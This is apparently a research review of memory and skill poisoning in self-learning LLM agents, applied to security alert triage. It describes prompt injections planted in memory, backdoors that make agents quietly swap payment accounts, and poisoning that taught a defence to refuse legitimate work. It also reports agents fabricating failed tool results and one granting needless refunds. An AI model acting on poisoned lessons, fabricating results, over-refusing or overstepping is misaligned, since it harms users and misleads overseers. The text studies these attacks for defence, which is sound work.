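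An agent that stores only cases can avoid the order effect. In another test, Pan and colleagues stored each case separately and retrieved the two most relevant to each question. Reversing the clean and poisoned orders changed neither the retrieved cases nor the agent's answers in any of 209 tests. But when some of the stored cases were fabrications, the agent still took the attacker's action on 50.2% of eligible questions. The false cases filled 83.5% of the retrieval slots, leaving little room for genuine cases to counter them.

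### What the defences missed

Pan and colleagues then tried five defences. The keyword filter looks for obvious commands and for attempts to override instructions. Memory sanitisation removes or rewrites suspicious text, and a language-model judge decides whether to admit each record. Task Shield checks whether instructions in memory and the agent's answer serve the current task. A-MemGuard works out what each case implies for the current question, sets aside cases that disagree with the consensus, and turns them into warnings. The table gives attack success rates on DeepSeek.

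| Defence | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Memory sanitisation | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| Language-model judge | 30.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
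| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

A-MemGuard reduced attack success the most, by an average of 8.2 percentage points, mostly because of the order test. It made the evidence and scope attacks only slightly less successful, had no effect on planted content, and made the selection attack marginally more successful.

On Claude, A-MemGuard again reduced the order attack, from 37.1% to 14.2%, but the evidence attack rose from 19.1% to 30.7%. With a clean lesson, A-MemGuard also made the agent answer 5.2% of eligible questions wrongly. The language-model judge had the largest average reduction on Claude, at only 2.9 points.

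Defences that look for disagreement between records have a weakness here, because a clean history often contains more disagreement than a poisoned one. In the scope test on DeepSeek, A-MemGuard set aside 46% of records from clean histories but only 18% from poisoned ones. A triage store that contains both routine maintenance and a few caught attacks could also look inconsistent. If a defence removed the attacks as outliers, it would remove the cases most likely to keep a benign rule narrow.

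These results may understate what better defences could do. All the defences that used a language model ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and none could check a case against outside records. A SOC could compare cases with its logs, which might expose fabricated ones. But genuine cases would pass that check even if their selection or order was misleading.

### Poison that survives in existing memory systems

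In most of these tests, the models wrote their lessons with memory software built for the benchmark. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) instead studied five existing open-source memory systems. The attacker acts only once, adding text to a document, message or other source that the agent reads through a tool. The text contains an instruction for later tasks, such as sending a small payment to the attacker. The agent then carries on with ordinary work.

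Using GPT-5.6 Luna, Yang and colleagues ran each memory system through 93 sequences of tasks, each set in a single domain such as banking or travel. They also had another model improve the planted text for each one by trial and error on separate practice tasks. Each cell below gives the result for the original text, then the improved text. "Followed" is the share of later tasks on which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

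| System | What it keeps | Stored | Retrieved on later tasks | Followed on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts and relations | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% |
| Letta | Searchable records and an always-visible summary | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% |
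| Memora | Facts linked to original sessions | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% |

Extracting facts gave some protection. Mem0, which keeps only the facts it extracts, lost the attacker's original text in about 40% of runs, though the improved version survived more often. Graphiti stored the text in nearly every run but usually retrieved facts that didn't include it. In Memora, a harmless fact could bring back the poisoned session through a link to its source. Links from lessons to cases could help an analyst investigate a mistake, but they could also bring attacker-written text back into a triage agent's prompt.

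The poison also spread to entries that the systems wrote or revised later. Among sessions that retrieved any poison, the share that retrieved some from these later entries was 18% to 40% with the original text and 37% to 63% with the improved text, depending on the system. The researchers kept each system from saving retrieved memories after a session, so the systems weren't just copying old entries into new ones. Records of the agent's actions may have carried the errors into the later entries.

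The attack was less effective when the memory already held other material. In sequences that mixed several kinds of task, agents that started with an empty memory followed the improved text on 3% to 14% of later tasks. After about 48 harmless conversations, this fell to 0% to 5%. But small rates per task can add up over a run, and with Memora the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of these runs.

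An attacker could put similar text in a command line that a triage agent reads in a log. MemoryDojo's rates may not apply to triage, because its attack plants an explicit instruction, and direct orders rarely worked on Canale's triage models. A cover story about authorised maintenance might survive extraction more easily, since it reads like an ordinary fact about the company, but the agent might instead retrieve some of the hundreds of records of real maintenance.

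## One attack that taught a defence to refuse too much

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, by Aymen Noor and Honglu Jiang, describes the closest experiment so far to a security agent learning from its own cases. The defence they attacked protects agents that use tools such as chat and banking software. It doesn't triage alerts, but it judges past episodes, writes general rules from them and applies those rules later. The planted instruction had to work only once, whereas in MemoryDojo the attacker wanted the agent to keep obeying one. The lasting damage came from the rule that the defence wrote in response.

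### How the defence writes its rules

The defence is called Self-Evolving Defense (SED). Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, proposed it as a way for an agent to learn from attacks without any retraining of the underlying model. Its lessons are called policies. Each policy has a scope, a list of warning signs, a list of responses and a note on the harm it should prevent. SED works in a loop:

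1. Before each task, a retriever picks up to three policies that resemble the request, plus any general policies that cover them. It adds them to the agent's instructions as "MANDATORY SECURITY RULES".
2. The agent does the task.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the request, the agent's actions and the tool results, and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it didn't, SED stores nothing.
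4. If it did, SED saves the episode with the judge's diagnosis, and a synthesiser (another call to a language model) writes up to three policies from it.
5. An organiser compares each new policy with the existing ones. It can merge duplicates, or write a general policy that covers a group of related ones.

Le and colleagues tested the defence against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that keeps revising its prompts until the model gives a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 98.0% of the time when the agent had no memory, 42.3% when it could see stored attack episodes, 28.1% when SED also wrote policies from them, and 17.8% when the organiser was added. Lessons did better than cases here, unlike in most of the household, shopping and science tests described earlier. But this comparison counted only successful attacks, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

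The synthesiser is also instructed to write narrow rules, each targeting one weakness rather than a broad category, whereas ExpeL was instructed to write general ones. Noor and Jiang's experiment shows that the synthesiser's instructions weren't enough to keep its rules narrow.

### One injection and the rule it produced

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads while it works. Noor and Jiang used AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, to place one in a simulated Slack workspace. The injection was an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, which ran on the model Nemotron-lightning-3.5, did so, and SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful.

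A good policy would make the agent ignore membership changes requested in untrusted content. SED could instead write a policy that treated all membership changes as unsafe. The agent then refused when a real user asked for one.

Le and colleagues say the judge decides which episodes SED learns from. According to Noor and Jiang, the released AgentDojo code used the benchmark's answer key for this. They switched to the judge because a deployed system has no answer key.

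They compared a clean memory with a poisoned one, with ten runs of each. Both contained an ordinary injection episode, but only the poisoned memory contained the membership episode, so any difference came from that episode and not from having a memory at all. They then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks and four unrelated tasks.

| Result | Clean memory | Poisoned memory |
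|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks solved | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks solved | 100% | 100% |

The defence still blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts against the poisoned memory. The same injection had worked in all six attempts against an agent with no memory. Poisoning SED therefore gave the attacker no access, but it stopped legitimate users from managing their own channels.

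The size of the effect varied. The agent solved 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch of ten poisoned runs, 52% in the second batch of ten, and 27% in a pilot with three runs. But all 20 runs in the two main batches did worse than the clean runs.

Adding more poisoned episodes didn't broaden the policy further. In OEP, by contrast, the attack grew stronger as attack cases made up more of the batch. SED needed only one harmful episode to write its rule, and it discards benign episodes, so no ordinary cases diluted the attack.

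The rule also stayed in memory throughout the harmless tasks the agent handled next. Over those tasks, its success on membership requests recovered to roughly 60–65%, but it still had trouble adding several people at once.

Le and colleagues had seen no such problem on AgentDojo, where their agent solved 89.7% of the ordinary tasks both with and without SED. They used a different model and didn't plant this attack. An average over many kinds of task can also hide a failure confined to one kind. A triage agent might likewise mishandle every alert from one tool with little change in its overall accuracy.

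### Models that ignored the injection

The attack also worked on gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently, because the synthesiser sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule. Three newer models resisted the injection, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each ignored it in eight Slack tests and eight banking tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored it in 16 banking tests, but Noor and Jiang give no figures for that model on Slack.

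Hidden instructions can still work on newer models. Le and colleagues tested Kimi K3 with no defence against other injections, which succeeded in 41% of tests with customer records, 26% with workflow tools and 37% with code. An attacker who needs only one success can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success.

Resistance to injections would probably help a triage agent less, because the agent can record a false case without obeying an attacker if it accepts a cover story, as the models in Canale's tests sometimes did.

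### Harmless episodes judged as harmful

SED can also learn an over-broad rule without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED then wrote restrictive policies from these episodes. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

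Figures from Le and colleagues suggest that the average drop in performance on harmless tasks may be small. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agent misuse, their agent scored 66.9% without memory and 64.7% with a frozen set of policies learned from harmful tasks. With the frozen policies, its rate of needless refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%, partly because some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a site on the Tor anonymity network. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar harmless tasks.

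A triage agent would make the equivalent error if it judged a routine maintenance job malicious and then escalated every job like it, though analysts would at least see the mistake.

### Five direct attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, in five ways:

- They tried to get the text of an injection copied into a stored policy, where the agent would read it as a rule. The synthesiser wrote a defensive rule about the episode and left the text out.
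- They flooded the memory with other entries to push a useful policy out of the results. It stayed near the top, because SED retrieves policies by relevance and not by age.
- They added related policies that they hoped the organiser would combine into an unsafe general rule. It kept or strengthened the existing protection.
- They forged evidence that a harmful action had taken place, in the form of audit logs, system notices and receipts. The judge believed none of the ten forgeries, and it still recognised real harmful actions in control tests.
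- They split a harmful action into steps that each looked innocent. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

These results suggest that being able to put text in front of a learning agent isn't always enough to control what it learns. MemoryDojo's general-purpose memory systems often preserved planted instructions, but SED's synthesiser didn't, perhaps because its job is to describe an attack rather than record what the agent read. In the attack that succeeded, the harmful action was real, the verdict was correct and the update was normal. The error arose only when the synthesiser wrote the rule.

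However, the tests were small. A judge that accepted a quarter of all forgeries would still reject ten in a row about one time in eighteen. Noor and Jiang don't give the number of attempts for the first three attacks.

The result for forged evidence may not carry over to triage either. SED's judge decides what the protected agent did, and it can check any claim against the agent's recorded actions. A triage agent must decide what someone else did on another machine, and the attacker may control some of the log fields the agent relies on. This suggests that forged evidence would be harder to recognise in a SOC, though that is an inference.

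### Why a "benign" lesson is a different risk

SED writes policies only from harmful episodes, and those policies only restrict the agent. Combining two restrictions normally gives the organiser another restriction, so no step in the loop would normally produce a rule such as "membership changes from this account are always safe".

A triage agent that learns from its benign closures can write permissive rules, such as "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign". Such an agent could over-generalise and dismiss real attacks, though this is an inference, not an experimental finding. SED's failure makes it more plausible, because its synthesiser dropped the condition that separated the attack from legitimate requests. The five failed attacks offer little reassurance, because SED was never built to learn what to allow.

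*Membrane*, the request-screening guard, comes closer to testing a permissive lesson because it learns both what to block and what to allow. The small effects of false feedback reported earlier come from two tests. In the first, the attacker labelled harmful requests as safe. With 20% poisoning, hardly any more of them got through, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. In the second, the attacker labelled safe requests as harmful. Wrongful refusals rose modestly with false feedback alone, but reached 32.1% when the attacker could write entries directly into the store.

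So the guard was much easier to push towards refusing than towards allowing. This may be because its underlying model had already learned to recognise dangerous requests during training, and a few false entries couldn't easily override that. A triage model has no comparable training on which scripts belong to a particular company, so it might give more weight to a false lesson about them.

### Pairing an attack with a harmless lookalike

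Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first comes from Membrane, which writes each lesson from a pair of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The lesson then covers both when to block and when to allow. For example, under a lesson about dangerous weapons, the guard might block a request for working instructions that is presented as research, but allow a discussion of safety procedures.

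Tests of *Membrane* show why it needs both halves. The researchers added parts to the guard's memory one at a time and measured how often the guard erred on chat requests and on tasks for an agent with tools. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful requests the guard let through, then the share of harmless requests it refused.

| What the memory adds | Chat requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
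| Nothing | 52.8% / 4.3% | 36.2% / 14.3% |
| Past cases with their verdicts | 42.4% / 1.9% | 30.3% / 12.7% |
| Lessons about what to block | 15.5% / 13.7% | 18.7% / 27.3% |
| A place in each lesson for exceptions | 13.7% / 12.2% | 20.8% / 29.3% |
| A harmless example for each harmful one | 13.2% / 3.7% | 22.3% / 13.2% |

Replacing cases with one-sided lessons stopped many more attacks, but it also caused many more wrongful refusals. Adding a field for exceptions to each lesson barely changed this. Wrongful refusals fell sharply only when the model had a harmless example to base the exceptions on. SED's policies also have a scope field, but the field alone may not stop the model from writing rules that are too broad.

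Pairing doesn't fully solve the problem. Most of the harmless examples for the chat tests were easy to recognise as harmless; human reviewers rated a sample 1.23 out of 5 on average for how harmful they looked. Membrane's memory reduced wrongful refusals from 56.9% to 33.5% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that other researchers designed to look dangerous. When the guard kept learning from a stream of new attacks, wrongful refusals rose in 11 of 12 tests, in one case from 5.1% to 17.0%.

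Noor and Jiang adapted the idea to SED by giving the synthesiser a matching harmless episode along with the attack. Nemotron solved 82% of the legitimate tasks with the harmless episode, compared with 52% in the same batch without it.

### Testing a rule before storing it

The second remedy is a write gate that checks how broad a proposed rule is:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests for the same type of action as the attack. They include adding one person, adding several people, inviting a colleague and inviting an outsider.
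2. The gate checks whether the rule is too broad. A simple program looks for rules that restrict adding, inviting or granting access without asking who made the request. A language model also checks whether the rule would block any of the eight requests.
3. If either check fails, the synthesiser rewrites the rule to allow requests that come from the user, while keeping the protection against the original attack. It gets at most two tries.
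4. The gate accepts the rewritten rule if it still detects the attack and is no longer too broad. If neither try works, the gate keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack and logs the problem.

In ten poisoned runs, the synthesiser proposed 25 rules. Fifteen were already narrow enough, the gate narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. The synthesiser therefore proposed an average of one overly broad rule per run, which may have been enough to cause the damage.

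The table shows the share of legitimate tasks each agent solved. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts under every condition.

| Memory | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the breadth gate | 88% | 60% |

On Nemotron, the gate's lead is three runs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The remedies differed more on individual tasks. When the task was to add several people at once, the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the gate and 3 of 10 with the matching example. On the other four tasks combined, it succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with the gate and 38 of 40 with the example. This suggests that a single example mainly helps with requests that resemble it.

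The ranking reversed on gpt-oss-120b. That comparison uses only the two tasks the model could reliably do with a clean memory, and Noor and Jiang don't give the number of trials. They suggest that the gate produced more precise rules, and that these helped only if the agent could tell a user's request from one in untrusted content. They didn't test this explanation.

Some refusals happened even when the rule contained the right exception, so rewording the rule can't prevent them all. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that use tools. Planted text could make them refuse safe requests, and in document-analysis tasks the result depended on its wording. Checking where the text came from helped, but the effect varied with the model and setting.

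Security researchers met a similar problem long before language models. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, studied systems that write their own filters against computer worms. In an allergy attack, the attacker tricks the system into writing a filter that also blocks normal traffic. In later work, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new filter on a sample of normal traffic fails when that traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devised two attacks that such a test couldn't stop. The breadth gate could have the same weakness, because it relies partly on eight invented requests. Its other check doesn't need a sample but covers only adding, inviting and granting access.

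### A gate for lessons that close alerts

SED's gate tests a restrictive rule against legitimate requests. A triage agent could use the same gate in reverse, testing permissive lessons against known attacks. The sketch below has no experimental results behind it.

If the agent proposed the lesson "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign", the gate would collect known malicious uses of that tool from escalated alerts, published attack reports and exercises in which the company's own testers play the attacker. The agent would triage each one twice, with and without the lesson. If it caught an attack without the lesson but closed the alert with it, the lesson would be too broad. A simpler check could reject any lesson that named a tool but no specific script, account or approved change request.

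The model would then rewrite the lesson using the attack it had missed, perhaps adding that the script must have a valid signature and match an approved change request. The new version would pass the gate only if it no longer hid any known attacks and still closed the alerts it came from.

If the rewriting failed, this gate should discard the lesson, because an agent without a permissive lesson only has to investigate another routine alert. SED's gate keeps a rule that is still too broad, because the agent might otherwise fall for the same attack again.

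REFINE's recall gate already does something similar for a whole triage procedure, using attacks from the company's own records. Testing each lesson separately would make a faulty one easier to find, but the company would need enough examples for each tool. A lesson that covers every use of the tool would fail on the first attack the agent could otherwise catch. A lesson that hides only 20% of attacks would pass a test of ten randomly chosen examples about 11% of the time, and an attacker could look for a method missing from the examples.

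The gate also depends on the original verdict being right. If the source case was really an attack, the narrowed lesson would still close alerts for the same malicious script. In the earlier invented example, the lesson would apply to as few as 2 alerts a month instead of 600, but those two would still be missed attacks. If one of the known attacks closely matched the source case, though, the model would find no valid way to separate them, which would give an analyst a reason to reopen the case.

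## Successful cases that teach an agent to permit too much

The rules that SED wrote made an agent too cautious. A lesson such as "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign" would make it too permissive. In several experiments, agents became less cautious as they learned, sometimes without any attacker. None of these agents triaged alerts, and most learned from tasks they had done well.

### A coding agent that refused less often

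*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and learned from 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds. With this memory, its success rate on such problems rose from 46% to 60%.

The researchers then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, meaning the share of requests for which a judge decided the agent had written working malicious code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

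The paper reports a 45% reduction in refusals. Of 160 requests, refusals fell from 159 to 87 and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. For the other 40 requests, the agent wrote code that didn't count as a successful attack. The drop in refusals is 45.0 percentage points, and the relative reduction is almost the same, at 45.3%, because the agent refused nearly every request at first.

The prompt that contained the memory also told the agent to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues didn't test that instruction without the memory, so it may explain some of the drop. When they instead told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%, while success on software problems stayed at 60%. This gives some support to triage designs that let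 the model overrule precedent, although the agent was still much less cautious than it had been without memory.

### Refunds and high ratings

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent that remembered how customers had rated its actions. They ran 100 conversations and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60, when it got much worse. Between conversations 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked for.

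The researchers conclude that a single incident can cause this kind of change. The timing fits this conclusion, but they didn't repeat the run without that conversation, and their test had only ten questions.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each memory held three successes, three failures and the past success rate of each action. For customer service, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. The agent could issue a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy, because refunds had the highest past success rate.

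None of the seven models acted inappropriately without a memory. In one run with a memory, GPT-5 acted inappropriately in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. These rates measure how models respond to a misleading score. The researchers designed the memories to favour the wrong action, so the rates don't indicate how often real scores are misleading.

The subject of the request also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the misleading record in all ten customer service cases but in none of the ten financial ones. In a medical case, it told a person with a gunshot wound to go to hospital, even though its memory showed low ratings for that advice. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training. A routine PowerShell alert doesn't look dangerous, so a triage agent might behave more like the customer service agent.

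The researchers also gave agents 30 tasks that needed a tool and made the tool fail. With a memory of past plans, Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 22 tasks, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-4.1 did so in 21, compared with 18. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, but a triage agent that made up the result of a failed log search could store a false case with convincing evidence.

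### Harmless experience and harmful requests

A later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested more models and checked whether longer prompts could explain the loss of caution. It is a separate paper from the one that examined agents' lessons for faults. The agents learned only from harmless tasks before receiving harmful ones. Some used Agent Workflow Memory with lessons written in advance, and others used ReasoningBank, which kept adding lessons as they worked.

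With the lessons written in advance, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks, two in web browsers and one in a simulated household. The increases ranged from 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by replacing the memories in ReasoningBank's prompts with extra instructions of about the same length. Each cell below gives the attack success rate with no memory, then with memories, then with the extra instructions.

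| Model | Browser tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% / 51.0% / 38.0% | 21.2% / 27.9% / 23.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% / 22.0% / 17.0% | 30.1% / 36.8% / 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% / 64.0% / 49.0% | 24.5% / 32.3% / 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% / 51.0% / 41.0% | 25.3% / 27.9% / 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% / 79.0% / 68.0% | 15.6% / 24.5% / 16.0% |

Longer instructions had little effect, so the increases seem to come from the content of the memories. Every change was an increase, though some were small, such as about seven extra tasks out of 269 for Qwen3-235B in the household setting.

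Three annotators then examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without memories and unsafely with them. The memories often described how to get something done but not when to stop. One lesson advised the agent to find and activate key components, such as lights. When a user asked for a lit candle in a cabinet, the agent cited that lesson and planned to light the candle and put it inside.

In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly fixed the format of the agent's plan rather than making the agent less cautious. The agent had seemed safe before only because it couldn't produce a workable plan. Among browser cases, this share was between 0% and 17%.

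Retrieving more memories made agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. In the household setting, an agent that retrieved seven or nine memories at a time did worse than one that retrieved one or three. The loss of safety didn't reverse over time, but it could be small. Over more than 800 harmless web tasks, the attack success rate of Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

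Zhao and colleagues next added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of completing those tasks made the agents less safe, while records of refusing them kept the attack success rate down, even when the memory also contained completions. But agents with refusals in memory completed fewer harmless tasks. A triage agent that remembered attacks it had escalated might likewise miss fewer later ones, but also escalate more alerts needlessly.

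The comparison with triage is inexact because an agent that refuses a request leaves it undone, whereas a triage agent finishes its task whether it closes an alert or escalates it. A habit of finishing tasks therefore wouldn't by itself favour "benign" verdicts, but it could if nearly all the finished cases in memory were judged benign, as they would be in a queue with few attacks.

### True successes that become a bad skill

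*SkillPoison*, the attack that uses only verified successes, shows more directly how a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. Zhang and colleagues start with a behaviour that is right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Their attacker chooses which successful cases the agent learns from and can attach notes to them, but can't change what happened in those cases or edit the finished skill. The attack works if the skill includes the behaviour without saying when it is right.

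They used the same model, tasks and skill-writing systems (AutoSkill and Trace2Skill) that they used for their adapted version of OEP. Each skill came from 15 cases. The table gives accuracy after ordinary learning, accuracy after the attack, and the attack success rate.

| Task | AutoSkill accuracy | AutoSkill attack success | Trace2Skill accuracy | Trace2Skill attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
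| Whether one sentence implies another | 94.0% → 24.0% | 73.7% | 92.0% → 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 80.0% → 57.6% | 17.9% | 78.6% → 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Writing code | 53.6% → 44.1% | 30.6% | 53.6% → 36.0% | 36.6% |

Guessing would get about half of the paraphrase questions right, so an accuracy of 3.8% means the skill made the agent answer wrongly almost every time. The harm in ordinary use would depend on how often the behaviour was wrong for the task.

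The attack succeeded more often when it used more cases. On paraphrases with Trace2Skill, its success rate was 23.5% with 5 cases, 73.5% with 10 and 95.7% with 15. Every case in a batch was part of the attack, so this experiment doesn't show whether mixing in ordinary cases would weaken it.

The true cases did little harm by themselves. The attack relied on its explanatory notes and on arranging the cases to show the behaviour succeeding across different kinds of task. Removing either made AutoSkill more accurate on the first two tasks than it was after ordinary learning. On code, removing either made little difference.

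An outside attacker would have trouble attaching such notes to a triage case. But a triage agent normally records its own reason for a verdict, which could have the same effect, though nobody has tested this in triage. For example, the agent might close several harmless PowerShell alerts and each time give as its reason only that the activity came from the admin tool, leaving out the script and the approved change request.

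### Extra actions that the task result doesn't reveal

An agent can complete a task and also do something its user never asked for. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studies an attacker who can only submit tasks, like any other user. The attacker tries to get a conditional rule into the agent's skill, so that a certain phrase or label in a later task triggers an extra action. In one scenario, the agent correctly edits an invoice but also replaces the payment account. The requested edit looks fine, so the user may not notice until the money has gone.

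The experiments used harmless stand-ins for such actions in question answering, office documents and spreadsheets. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the original task correctly and also performed the extra action. With Qwen3-VL-235B, the average success rate was 45.6% for one skill-writing system and 51.1% for the other, compared with 51.7% when the rule was written directly into the skill. With GPT-5.5, the two systems reached 70.0% and 70.6%.

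Most of the difference in attack success between GPT-5.5 and Qwen comes from how well they did the original tasks, although Luo and colleagues conclude that stronger models amplify the attack. An attack counts as successful only if the agent also gets the original task right, which GPT-5.5 did more often. Among correctly completed tasks that contained the trigger, Qwen performed the extra action 91% of the time with one system and 98% with the other, compared with 98% and 100% for GPT-5.5.

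As with *SkillPoison*, the attack's success depended heavily on the records' description of the behaviour. When the records included the extra action but no stated rule, the attack succeeded only 6.1% and 18.3% of the time with Qwen.

Ordinary cases gave limited protection against the attack, which succeeded 51.7% of the time when half the records were poisoned and 39.4% of the time when only 5 of 40 were. After up to five further updates from ordinary work, the rate was still between 42.2% and 46.7%. Models trained as safety filters didn't reliably help. Using one lowered the rate from 53.9% to 43.3% at the smaller of two model sizes but raised it from 47.8% to 51.7% at the larger.

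*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) found that repetition had an even sharper effect. With 1 poisoned record among 30, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 runs. With 2 it succeeded in 21, and with 3 in all 25. According to the paper, one odd record can pass for an accident, but two consistent ones look like a pattern the system is supposed to learn. OEP, by contrast, had little effect when attack cases were a small part of the batch.

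That result may not be robust. The same paper reports overall success rates from 70% to 100% across four models, but when Zhang and colleagues tried its attack in a preliminary test, none of 18 attempts produced the complete rule. In their main tests, the attack succeeded on 7% to 94% of questions.

If two records can be enough, a random sample offers less protection than it seems to. In the earlier invented example, an attacker stages 30 of the 600 monthly PowerShell launches, so a random batch of 30 cases would include at least two staged launches about 45% of the time. But two might not be enough in triage, because staged maintenance jobs don't contain a written rule, which the poisoned records in these experiments could.

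### Why a missed attack can look like a success

In these experiments, success was easy to check. The customer service agent succeeded if it got a high rating, and the spreadsheet agent succeeded if it made the requested edit. Neither check covered the harm, which was an unnecessary refund or an unwanted change elsewhere in the file.

The equivalent check in triage is whether anyone complains after the agent closes an alert. The agent gets no correction for a missed attack unless someone discovers the attack and links it to the closed case. Suppose this happens for one missed attack in ten. The table applies that rate to the 480 alerts a month the agent closes because of its PowerShell lesson.

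| | Quiet month | After attackers start using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks among the 480 closures | 2.4 | 16 |
| Missed attacks that someone links to the closed case | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| Closures that are really correct | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Closures that look correct | 99.95% | 99.67% |

The number of missed attacks rises almost sevenfold, but the lesson's apparent success rate falls by less than a third of a percentage point.

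Escalating alerts would look much less successful than closing them. If the agent escalated 20 alerts from the tool in the quiet month and one was an attack, analysts would mark the other 19 as needless. A memory that listed past success rates, like the customer service agent's, would show about 100% for closing alerts and 5% for escalating them. REFINE's recall requirement counters this pressure to close alerts, but only for attacks that analysts recognised.

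The experiments provide evidence that agents can learn harmful behaviour from a misleading measure of success. The claim that triage creates such a measure is an argument based on how SOCs handle closed alerts. None of these studies measured how often a SOC finds a missed attack and corrects the old verdict, and the one-in-ten figure is invented.

Corrections may be more common than that, because one attack often sets off several alerts, and analysts may discover the attack through an alert that stayed open, as in Canale's simulation.

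A designer could have the agent record unreviewed closures as "unknown" and learn only from reviewed ones. This would leave the agent with far fewer cases to learn from. But if a lesson led the agent to miss an attack, that case could reinforce the lesson only if the reviewer missed the attack too.

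## Tracing a lesson to its source cases

Suppose an analyst discovers that a triage agent closed a real attack because of the lesson "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign". The analyst has to find the case behind the lesson, partly because other lessons may rest on the same case. But lessons seldom mention any cases, and a lesson can come from a case in three different senses.

### Supplied, cited and causal cases

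The supplied cases are the ones the software gave the model to write the lesson from. The cited cases are the ones the model names as its reasons. The causal cases are the ones without which the model would have written a different lesson.

Suppose the agent is supplied with five closed investigations and draws a lesson from them. It might cite cases 1 and 4 because they are the clearest examples of routine maintenance. But the lesson might be broad only because of case 3, in which the agent wrongly closed an alert for a malicious script. An analyst who reopened only the cited cases would find two sound investigations and miss the error in case 3.

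Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the two Wang groups discussed earlier, compare the evidence for such links in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. Software can log which cases it supplied to the model, so that link is reliable. A citation is only the model's own report, and they rank it as the weakest kind of link because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. A causal link usually has to be inferred afterwards, for example by rerunning the step without the case. They also distinguish causing an action from supporting it, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

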